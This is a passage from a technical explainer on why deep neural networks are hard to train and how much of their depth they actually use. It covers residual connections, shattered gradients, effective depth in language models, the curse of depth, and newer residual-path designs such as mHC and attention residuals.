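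He and colleagues removed the gate, so that a block of two or three layers outputs x + F(x). They reasoned from the copying argument that if a block should pass its input on unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. A plain block would have to learn to copy its input through several nonlinear layers.

The same formula gives the error signal a direct way back. Write x₁ for the input to the first block, x₂ for the input to the second and so on, up to x_L at the top. Each block adds its correction, so the value at the top is the value at any lower block l plus all the corrections in between:

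x_L = x_l + F_l(x_l) + … + F_{L−1}(x_{L−1}).

By the chain rule, the slope of the error E with respect to x_l is

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂(F_l + … + F_{L−1})/∂x_l).

Because of the 1, the error signal can travel from the top to block l without passing through any weights. In a plain chain of 50 single-unit layers, each with a slope of 0.01, the error signal is multiplied by 0.01⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In a residual chain of 50 single-unit blocks with the same slope, it is multiplied by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), a follow-up by the same group, gives the derivation for blocks that do nothing after the addition. The 2015 blocks applied a ReLU after the addition, so their path was not completely direct.

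On ImageNet, the percentages of photographs for which the first guess was wrong were as follows.

| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| 50 | – | 22.85% |
| 101 | – | 21.75% |
| 152 | – | 21.43% |

The plain and residual networks in the first two rows have the same number of weights, so the difference at 34 layers comes from the connections alone. On CIFAR-10, the error of residual networks fell from 8.75 per cent with 20 layers to 6.43 per cent with 110. A network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1 per cent but a test error of 7.93 per cent. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 training images.

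These results show that residual connections solve degradation, but they do not show that the direct path is the reason. If the error signals in the plain networks already had healthy sizes, those networks did not need a path that protects their size. He and colleagues found some support for their own reasoning. The layers inside residual blocks generally had smaller outputs than the same layers in plain networks, and adding blocks made the outputs smaller still, so each block made only a small correction.

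### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) looked for a problem with gradients other than their size. They built networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights, and computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one input gave almost no information about the slope at the next.

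In layers of n ReLU units, each input activates half the units, so starting weights of variance 2/n keep the variance of the gradient constant. Two different inputs typically have only a quarter of the units active in common, and only these units contribute to the covariance of their gradients. Each layer therefore multiplies that covariance by ¼ · n · 2/n = ½. Because the variance stays constant, the correlation also halves at each layer. After L layers it is 1/2ᴸ, or about one millionth after 20 layers.

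This harms training because each step uses the average gradient of a batch. If 256 gradients of equal size are unrelated, their average is about a sixteenth as long as each of them and points in a largely random direction. Momentum, too, helps only if successive gradients point in similar directions. On CIFAR-10, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the average gradient, relative to the variation among gradients within a batch, shrank much faster with depth in plain networks than in residual ones.

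Residual connections alone do not prevent this. Each block doubles the variance but multiplies the covariance by only 1.5, so the correlation falls to ¾ of its value at each block and is below one millionth after 50 blocks. Adding batch normalisation slows the decline to 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, because the running total grows and each new block contributes a smaller share of it. If the network also multiplies each correction by 0.1, the predicted correlation after 100 layers is 0.7.

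In plain networks, by contrast, batch normalisation makes shattering worse. Without it, many units in the upper layers are on for every input or off for every input, so different inputs activate the same units. Normalisation switches most units on for about half the inputs, which makes better use of the units but also makes the gradients for different inputs less correlated. This could explain why the normalised plain networks of 2015 got worse with depth, even though normalisation helps shallower networks.

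To test the idea, Balduzzi and colleagues designed an initialization that makes an untrained network linear. Each unit outputs both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and the next layer multiplies the first by W and the second by −W. The two products sum to Wz, so the network's slope is initially the same for every input. The network becomes nonlinear as training changes the two sets of weights differently. On CIFAR-10, plain networks of up to 198 layers with this initialization did about as well as residual networks. Plain networks with ordinary initialization got steadily worse with depth, and at 198 layers the ReLU version did worse than a linear classifier, which gets 40 per cent right.

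The special initialization also used orthogonal matrices, which stretch every direction equally, so the experiment addressed two possible faults at once. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training and left open how it affects later training.

### Very deep plain networks

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, trained plain convolutional networks of up to 10,000 layers by changing only the starting weights and using tanh units. If the starting weights are too small, the signals from different inputs become more alike from layer to layer and the gradients vanish. If they are too large, small differences between inputs grow and the gradients explode. Xiao and colleagues chose weights on the boundary between these two cases, made each filter orthogonal, and set all its weights to zero except those at its centre.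 The 10,000-layer network was 99 per cent accurate on MNIST and 82 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, and it needed no more passes through the data than a 1,250-layer network.

One comparison separates the effect of the gradients' average size from the effect of their spread over directions. Two 4,000-layer networks had starting weights with the same variance, chosen to keep the average size of the gradients constant across layers. The network with ordinary random weights was still below 60 per cent accuracy on MNIST after about 60 passes through the data, while the one with orthogonal weights reached 95 per cent after about seven. Keeping the average size constant is therefore not enough to make a network this deep train quickly.

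Adding layers to these networks stopped improving their accuracy on new images somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. A network with only 50 layers got 89.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, partly because, unlike the very deep networks, it did not shrink the images early on to save computation. With orthogonal filters that were not restricted to their centres, networks with thousands of layers fitted the training images perfectly but did worse on new ones as depth grew. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and normalisation probably help networks learn suitable functions, as well as making them trainable.

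Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, worked on the harder ImageNet task and tracked how the similarity between two inputs changes from layer to layer. In a deep plain network, nearly all pairs of inputs end up almost equally similar, whatever they looked like at first, so the output carries little usable information about the input. The researchers prevented this by scaling and shifting each activation function. Plain networks of about 100 layers then trained as fast as residual networks with normalisation, but only with stronger training methods, either Shampoo or K-FAC (which approximately corrects for curvature). The plain networks trained more slowly with ordinary gradient descent, and with either K-FAC or gradient descent they did worse on new photographs than the residual networks.

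Zhang and colleagues improved the results with a ReLU that has a small slope for negative inputs, chosen to suit the network's depth. These are the accuracies on ImageNet after 90 passes through the data:

| Layers | Training method | Residual, normalised | Plain, adjusted ReLU | Plain, ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | K-FAC | 76.4% | 74.6% | 72.6% |
| 50 | Gradient descent | 76.3% | 71.0% | 63.7% |
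| 101 | K-FAC | 77.8% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| 101 | Gradient descent | 77.9% | 70.0% | 41.6% |

Replacing only the training method, gradient descent, with another raised the accuracy of the 101-layer plain network with ordinary ReLU from 41.6 to 71.8 per cent. The residual networks did equally well with both methods. This is good evidence that plain networks have badly curved error surfaces. Under gradient descent, batch normalisation raised the accuracy of the 50-layer plain network from 63.7 to 72.6 per cent, but that of the 101-layer network only from 41.6 to 43.4 per cent.

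Extra depth helped the residual networks but mostly did not help the plain ones. With K-FAC and twice as much training, plain networks with adjusted ReLU reached 76.0 per cent accuracy with 50 layers and 75.9 with 101. With gradient descent, the extra layers raised their accuracy from 72.3 to 73.8 per cent, but the plain networks remained well behind the residual ones. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, at the start of training, a plain network with adjusted ReLU changes the similarity between inputs exactly as a certain residual network does. The method therefore partly reproduces the effect of residual connections.

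*Excitation* (2026) reports another case where the training method can partly replace residual connections. Under standard methods, networks with 10 and 20 layers that sent each input through only some of their units and had no residual connections did no better than guessing. A modified method raised their accuracy to 17 and 33 per cent, which is still poor.

In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) plotted how the error of such networks changed as they moved the trained weights in two random directions. The error surface became chaotic as the networks got deeper, unless they had residual connections, which kept it smooth. The plots fit the K-FAC results, but they show only two directions out of hundreds of thousands, and only around the weights where training ended.

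Theorems cover simpler cases. Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, proved that residual networks without activation functions have no poor local minima at any depth. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves a similar result for a special kind of ReLU network with one hidden layer and a linear path from input to output. *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026) argues that residual connections put a randomly initialised network in a state where training can make progress, and presents this as an addition to the vanishing-gradient explanation. According to *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025), nobody has yet rigorously explained why very deep networks train well.

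### Separating the explanations

| Repair | Explanation it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | gradient size and saturation in sigmoid networks; uneven curvature in general | why normalised plain networks get worse beyond about 20 layers |
| Residual connections | gradient size, shattering and curvature, all at once | which of these effects matters |
| Linear start | shattering | whether the orthogonal weights did the work; what happens later in training |
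| Orthogonal filters at the start | uneven stretching of different directions | why thousands of extra layers add no accuracy |
| Adjusted activation functions with K-FAC | loss of information about the input, and curvature | why plain networks still do worse on new images |
| More training steps | too little computing power | why tripling the steps did not cure degradation in 2015 |

The last row is the main test of Hinton's view that researchers lacked data and computing power. Degradation raises the error on the training images, so a shortage of data cannot cause it. Computing power matters more, since Zhang and colleagues found that gradient descent caught up with K-FAC on a 50-layer plain network after about twice as many passes through the data.

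An experiment to separate the other explanations could use the 20- and 56-layer plain networks in which He and colleagues found degradation, with a 56-layer residual network as a control. The outcome would be the training error after a fixed number of steps, over several random starts, with the best step size for each case. The experimenter would train every network in four ways:

- with ordinary gradient descent and momentum
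- with the step for each layer rescaled to a fixed fraction of the size of its weights, which removes differences in gradient size between layers
- with the gradient of all 50,000 images at every step, which removes the noise from averaging unrelated gradients over a small batch
- with K-FAC, which corrects for curvature.

If gradient size causes degradation, rescaling the steps should bring the 56-layer plain network down to the training error of the 20-layer one. If noise from shattered gradients is the cause, computing each gradient from all the images should do the same. If only K-FAC works, curvature is the best explanation. K-FAC also evens out gradient sizes between layers, so comparing it with rescaled steps is essential.

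Zhang and colleagues came close to the third condition when they varied the batch size for a 50-layer plain network with adjusted ReLU. Accuracy with gradient descent fell from 72.7 per cent with 512 images per batch to 62.0 per cent with 4,096. But they kept the number of passes through the data the same, so the network trained with 4,096 images per batch also took an eighth as many steps.

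## Do networks today use the depth they are given?

Residual connections, normalisation and well-scaled starting weights have made networks of a hundred layers routine. Frontier language models still have on the order of a hundred layers, even with hundreds of billions of weights, as Everett (2026) notes in *Transforming Rank*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights but only 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

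Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared 132 openly available language models and found that deeper models tend to score higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for other measures of size. But when they examined the internals of some of these models, they found that the second half of the layers computed little that later layers used.

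### Measuring effective depth

In a transformer, residual connections keep a running sum h of the values for each word, and every layer adds a correction Δ to it. Effective depth is the number of layers that contribute substantially to the answer, and researchers estimate it in several ways.

The simplest test is to compare the length of Δ with the length of h. The direction of Δ is also informative. If Δ is perpendicular to h, the layer has probably added something new. If it points the same way as h, the layer strengthens what is already there, and if it points the opposite way, the layer erases some of it.

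Another way is to skip a layer and see which later layers change. If layer l normally adds Δₗ, and adds Δₗ′ when an earlier layer is missing, the change is

‖Δₗ′ − Δₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖.

For example, if layer 40 normally adds (3, 4) and adds (3, 3) when layer 10 is missing, the change is 1/5, or 0.2. Csordás and colleagues took the largest change over all words and prompts, in case a late layer matters only occasionally. They then averaged the changes that each layer causes in all later layers to get an effect e for that layer, and combined the effects into a depth score,

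(1 · e₁ + 2 · e₂ + 3 · e₃ + …) / (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …).

Four layers with effects of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 have a score of 1.9. The score rises when later layers account for a larger share of the total effect.

A third method, the logit lens, takes the running sum after an earlier layer and turns it into word probabilities using the model's final step. If this prediction is already close to the final one, the remaining layers only adjust it.

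### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás and colleagues mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, on ten school maths problems. The corrections became much smaller relative to the running sum at about the middle of the model, and grew again only in the last few layers. The layers also switched there from mostly erasing what was already in the sum to mostly strengthening it. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers added, but it affected the prediction of the current word about as much as skipping an early layer did. The logit lens also showed the prediction starting to settle around the middle.

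They then skipped layers only for the earlier words of a text and measured the effect on later words. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top, so the second half was not computing results that the model reused for later words. The model's design partly explains this, because what layer 75 computes for one word can reach only layers 76 to 80 of the words after it. But it does not explain why the effect drops so sharply at the middle.

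Harder problems did not shift computation to later layers. The depth score stayed the same across difficulty levels in a set of competition maths problems, and across questions that chain together different numbers of facts. This test may be too coarse to detect a small shift. If each extra fact took one extra layer, a question with four facts would need only two more layers than a question with two, and an average over 80 layers could easily miss that. A language model can chain two steps in a single pass, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it infers Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas.

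Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers) to see what a bigger model does with its extra layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers, as deeper image networks seemed to do in a 2020 comparison.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the measurements to four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They defined effective depth as the layer where the corrections switch from erasing to strengthening, the gap between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum, or the overlap between the five most likely words in the two predictions first exceeds 0.3. The table gives that layer's position as a share of total depth, on school maths problems.

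| Model | Layers | Erasing to strengthening | Prediction gap halved | Top words overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| 14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues concluded that the share of their depth that models use stays about the same as they grow, and that much of the depth goes unused. The conclusion about unused depth depends on the first measure. By the last measure, the 14B model's most likely words hardly resemble its final choices until the top two or three layers. Hu and colleagues also warn that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, the prediction gap gives an effective depth of 7 per cent on school maths and 75 per cent on a test of everyday knowledge.

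Models' effective depth stayed about the same after they were trained to write out long chains of reasoning, and it was also about the same on competition problems as on school maths. Writing may replace depth here, because a model can use an intermediate result it has written in its next pass through all the layers. It can therefore carry out a long calculation without a deep computation for any single word.

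*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) examined a relational reasoning task and found that training affects whether models use more layers for harder problems. GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on the task with few restrictions used more layers on harder versions and reached plausible answers earlier on easier ones. The effect was weaker when training also preserved the models' general language ability. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that later layers also contribute less in models of protein sequences. In models with 15 billion weights, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. Some of these models do not generate their sequences in order, so next-item prediction cannot be the only cause of weak later layers.

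### The curse of depth

Sun and co-workers gave the problem its name, the curse of depth, in 2025, and traced it to the position of the normalisation step. In most current transformers each block normalises its input and then adds its output to the running sum:

x_{l+1} = x_l + F(norm(x_l)).

Because F always receives an input of standard size, its outputs start out about equally large at every layer, while the sum keeps growing. If each layer adds an unrelated vector of length 1 to a sum that starts at length 1, the sum is about √(l + 1) long after l layers. The next correction is then half as long as the sum after three layers and a tenth as long after 99. Normalisation also divides by the length of the sum, so the same change in the sum has less effect on what a later layer computes. A late layer therefore nearly copies its input.

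Unlike in the vanishing gradient problem of earlier decades, the error signal reaches the lower layers easily through the residual path, but the later layers contribute little. Everett describes this as a trade-off. Skip connections keep the gradient from collapsing into a few directions, but as more of the signal bypasses the layers, the network acts more like a collection of shallow ones. Normalising before each block shifts the later layers towards this behaviour. The analysis covers networks of feedforward blocks at the start of training, so it explains a tendency rather than how a trained language model behaves.

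Training could undo the effect by giving later layers larger weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, discourages this.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on language models of equal width with 12 to 32 layers, choosing the best step size for each. It counted a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the error by more than 10 per cent. Perplexity, in the table below, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

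| Layers | Weights | Effective layers | Perplexity | Everyday-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 | 47.24% |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 | 47.24% |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 | 47.50% |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 | 48.63% |

Twenty extra layers yielded six more effective layers and a small improvement. The starting count is uncertain because Muhtar and colleagues also give the 12-layer model a score of 0.75, which would mean nine effective layers. Either way, deeper models used more layers, but a shrinking share of them.

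If layers mostly refine the representation, returns should shrink as depth grows. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) contrasts layers that assemble new concepts with layers that take small steps along a smooth path. With the second kind, error usually falls as a power of the depth. If the error above some floor is inversely proportional to depth, going from 16 to 24 layers should help twice as much as going from 24 to 32. This matches Muhtar and colleagues' models, where the logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.0088 and then 0.0044. But going from 12 to 16 layers, which should have helped as much as going from 16 to 24, helped only about half as much.

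Muhtar and colleagues then doubled the depth from 16 to 32 layers while keeping the number of weights at 1.2 billion. Average accuracy on two tests fell by 0.5 points, and the share of effective layers fell from 0.75 to 0.53. Longer training texts and moderate weight decay raised both figures. Adding shared attention computations and mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small networks but run only a few for each word, raised accuracy to 4.6 points above the 16-layer model's and returned the share to 0.75.

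They credit these changes with slowing the growth of the running sum, but a smaller sum is not enough. The strongest weight decay they tried reduced the sum the most but ruined the model, with a perplexity of 773. Moderate weight decay made more layers effective, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that weight decay keeps the later layers weak.

### Up to 512 layers

Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, dispute that the growing sum is a fault. They trained narrow language models with 48 to 512 layers and 18 to 111 million weights, using several arrangements of normalisation. The standard design stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. Normalising after each addition made training diverge from 192 layers on. LayerNorm Scaling, Sun and co-workers' remedy, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√(l + 1), did worse beyond 96 layers.

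Their own method, LayerRoPE, gives all layers one shared list of gains and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the layer's number l. The main part of the factor is

e^α · (l + 1)^β,

where training sets α and β separately for what a block reads and what it writes. With α = 0 and β = ½, for instance, layer 99 would have ten times the gain of layer 0. A second part of the factor rotates the gains slightly. In a larger model with 1.3 billion weights, training turned down what each block reads and turned up what it writes, so the variance of the running sum was 4 to 100 times as large as in the standard design. With LayerRoPE the error fell almost steadily all the way to 512 layers, though the 512-layer result comes from a single run.

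So the growth of the sum is not harmful by itself, and may harm a network only when the layers' outputs do not grow with it. However, these tests measured prediction error, which 512 layers of small refinements could also lower.

### Growing a network during training

Adding layers gradually during training can also make a model use its later layers. MIDAS, a method by Saunshi and co-workers, first trains a few layers, then inserts a copy of the middle block and trains again, repeating this until the network has its full depth. It resembles the layer-wise pre-training of 2006, except that all the layers keep learning the final task.

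*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training with MIDAS and with the paper's own variant, LIDAS. In a model with eight layers in blocks of four, MIDAS copies layers 1 to 4, while LIDAS copies the central layers, 3 to 6. All the models in the table have 1.7 billion weights and the same final design.

| Training | Error on new text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
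|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.75% | 34.84% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.38% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07% | 40.88% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59% | 47.34% |

The grown models trained 29 per cent faster and had higher depth scores. On a task that involves tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising to the last layer. LayerNorm Scaling, which was meant to raise the depth score, lowered it. In a smaller model with 360 million weights, MIDAS did slightly worse than ordinary training on the simple reasoning tasks.

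The depth that growing a network recovers may not add new levels of abstraction. Kapl and colleagues found that swapping whole blocks of layers hurt the grown models less than the ordinary ones, and that each layer's role within a block repeats from block to block. The grown models seem to apply one computation several times, like the vision transformers with a single repeated block.

### Two redesigned residual paths

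Other researchers have changed the running sum itself. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and co-workers introduced in 2024, replace the single sum with several, usually four. Each layer takes a mixture of the sums as input, adds its output to all of them in learned proportions, and mixes them with one another using a small table of weights.

Nothing limits the mixing, so the signal can grow exponentially with depth, as it can in a plain network. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the signal was amplified by a factor of up to about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion weights, and that the training error jumped after about 12,000 steps.

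Xie and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed a remedy called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which requires every row and column of the mixing table to add up to 1, with no negative entries. For example, a table with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns the values 10 and 2 into 7.6 and 4.4, keeping the total at 12. Products of such tables have the same property, so the total stays the same through any number of layers. To build such a table, the model makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The rows and columns then add up to only approximately 1, but the largest amplification fell to about 1.6.

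| 27-billion-weight model | School maths | Competition maths | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual path | 46.7% | 22.0% | 59.0% |
| Hyper-connections | 53.2% | 26.4% | 63.0% |
| mHC | 53.8% | 26.0% | 63.4% |

Most of the gain comes from having several sums, and the constraint mainly makes training stable. The four sums add 6.7 per cent to training time. DeepSeek has since adopted the design in its released models, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

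Attention residuals, from Moonshot's Kimi Team, drop the running sum. In *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a layer's input is a weighted average of the outputs v₀, v₁, … of everything before it, starting with the word's initial values:

input = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Each layer has a learned list of numbers, q. Each earlier output is normalised, and its dot product with q is its score. The weights α are the exponentials of the scores, divided by the sum of those exponentials. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If q starts at zero, every earlier output has the same weight at first. Because the weights add up to 1, the layer's input does not keep growing with depth. Layer 60 can also use layer 5's output directly.

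Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so the practical version adds up outputs within blocks of layers and averages over the blocks. Large experiments use about eight blocks, according to Raschka's explainer, also called *Attention Residuals*. The Kimi Team trained a model with and without the change. The model has 48 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active for any one word. With the change, accuracy rose from 36.9 to 44.4 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 73.5 to 74.6 per cent on MMLU. Models using the method had the same error as ordinary models trained with 1.25 times as much computation. Kimi K3 uses it, with an overhead of about 4 per cent in training and 2 per cent in use.

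Results from separate tests are less consistent. In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) trained models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, and attention residuals had a lower error than both ordinary residual connections and hyper-connections at every size. On a second collection of texts, the billion-weight model with attention residuals did worse than the ordinary design, though those runs started q at random values instead of zero. In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) stored earlier outputs in a table of fixed size, and their models had lower perplexity than both mHC and attention residuals at 400 million and 1.5 billion weights.

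Chen and colleagues report that their change made the size of layer outputs and gradients more even across depth, as a fix for the curse of depth should. Higher scores at a fixed depth are weaker evidence that it worked, since a better path between layers can raise scores even if the later layers keep refining the same prediction.

### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

The clearest case of added depth bringing new abilities comes from outside language, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting. Networks in this field have usually had two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Javali and colleagues used up to 1,024, with residual connections and normalisation. Without rewards or demonstrations, the networks learned to judge which actions lead to which later situations, and the simulated robots they controlled then had to reach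 goals on command.

As the networks got deeper, performance rose 2-fold to 50-fold, often in a jump at a particular depth. With a four-layer network, a simulated humanoid threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 layers it walked upright. In a maze, a humanoid fell over with 64 layers but learned to vault the wall with 256. Widening the networks helped less than deepening them. Common methods that learn from estimated future rewards, however, gained little from more than about four layers.

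### Training failure, or a task that needs no more layers?

Unused layers in a trained model fit either explanation. Telling them apart requires a task for which a better use of the layers is known to exist. One candidate is following a chain of definitions (a is 7, b equals a, c equals b, and so on). An engineer can set a transformer's weights by hand so that each layer follows one link, then train the same architecture from random weights on unlimited examples. If the trained network makes more errors on its training examples than the hand-built one, training has failed, by the same reasoning that He and colleagues applied to their plain networks. If it solves long chains with few layers, the task needed fewer layers than it seemed to. This is quite possible, because layers that each double the length of the links can cover 32 links in five steps.

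Nobody can set the weights by hand for ordinary text, so a test there has to vary the training while keeping the design and data fixed. Kapl and colleagues' comparison comes closest to this. Growing the network gave the same error on new text as ordinary training but better reasoning, so ordinary training had missed a better solution for reasoning. The equal error also means that extra depth barely helps in predicting ordinary text, so a model can leave it unused without doing worse at what it was trained for.

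The training objective may be part of the reason networks do not make full use of their depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths questions, and these used more depth for later steps of a calculation. A fine-tuned Llama model did not do so on most of the examples they tried. The small transformers used more of their layers on the answers when they did not also have to predict the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. On one set of longer multiplications and divisions, removing the need to predict the questions raised accuracy from 41 to 48 per cent in a standard transformer, and from 36 to 63 per cent in one that reuses its layers.

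A deep network's extra layers would be unnecessary if a model with half the layers and the same number of weights matched it on hard reasoning after equally careful training. Muhtar and colleagues' 16-layer model beat their first 32-layer model, but their improved 32-layer model beat both. We could credit that gain to depth only if the 16-layer model received the same improvements and still did worse.
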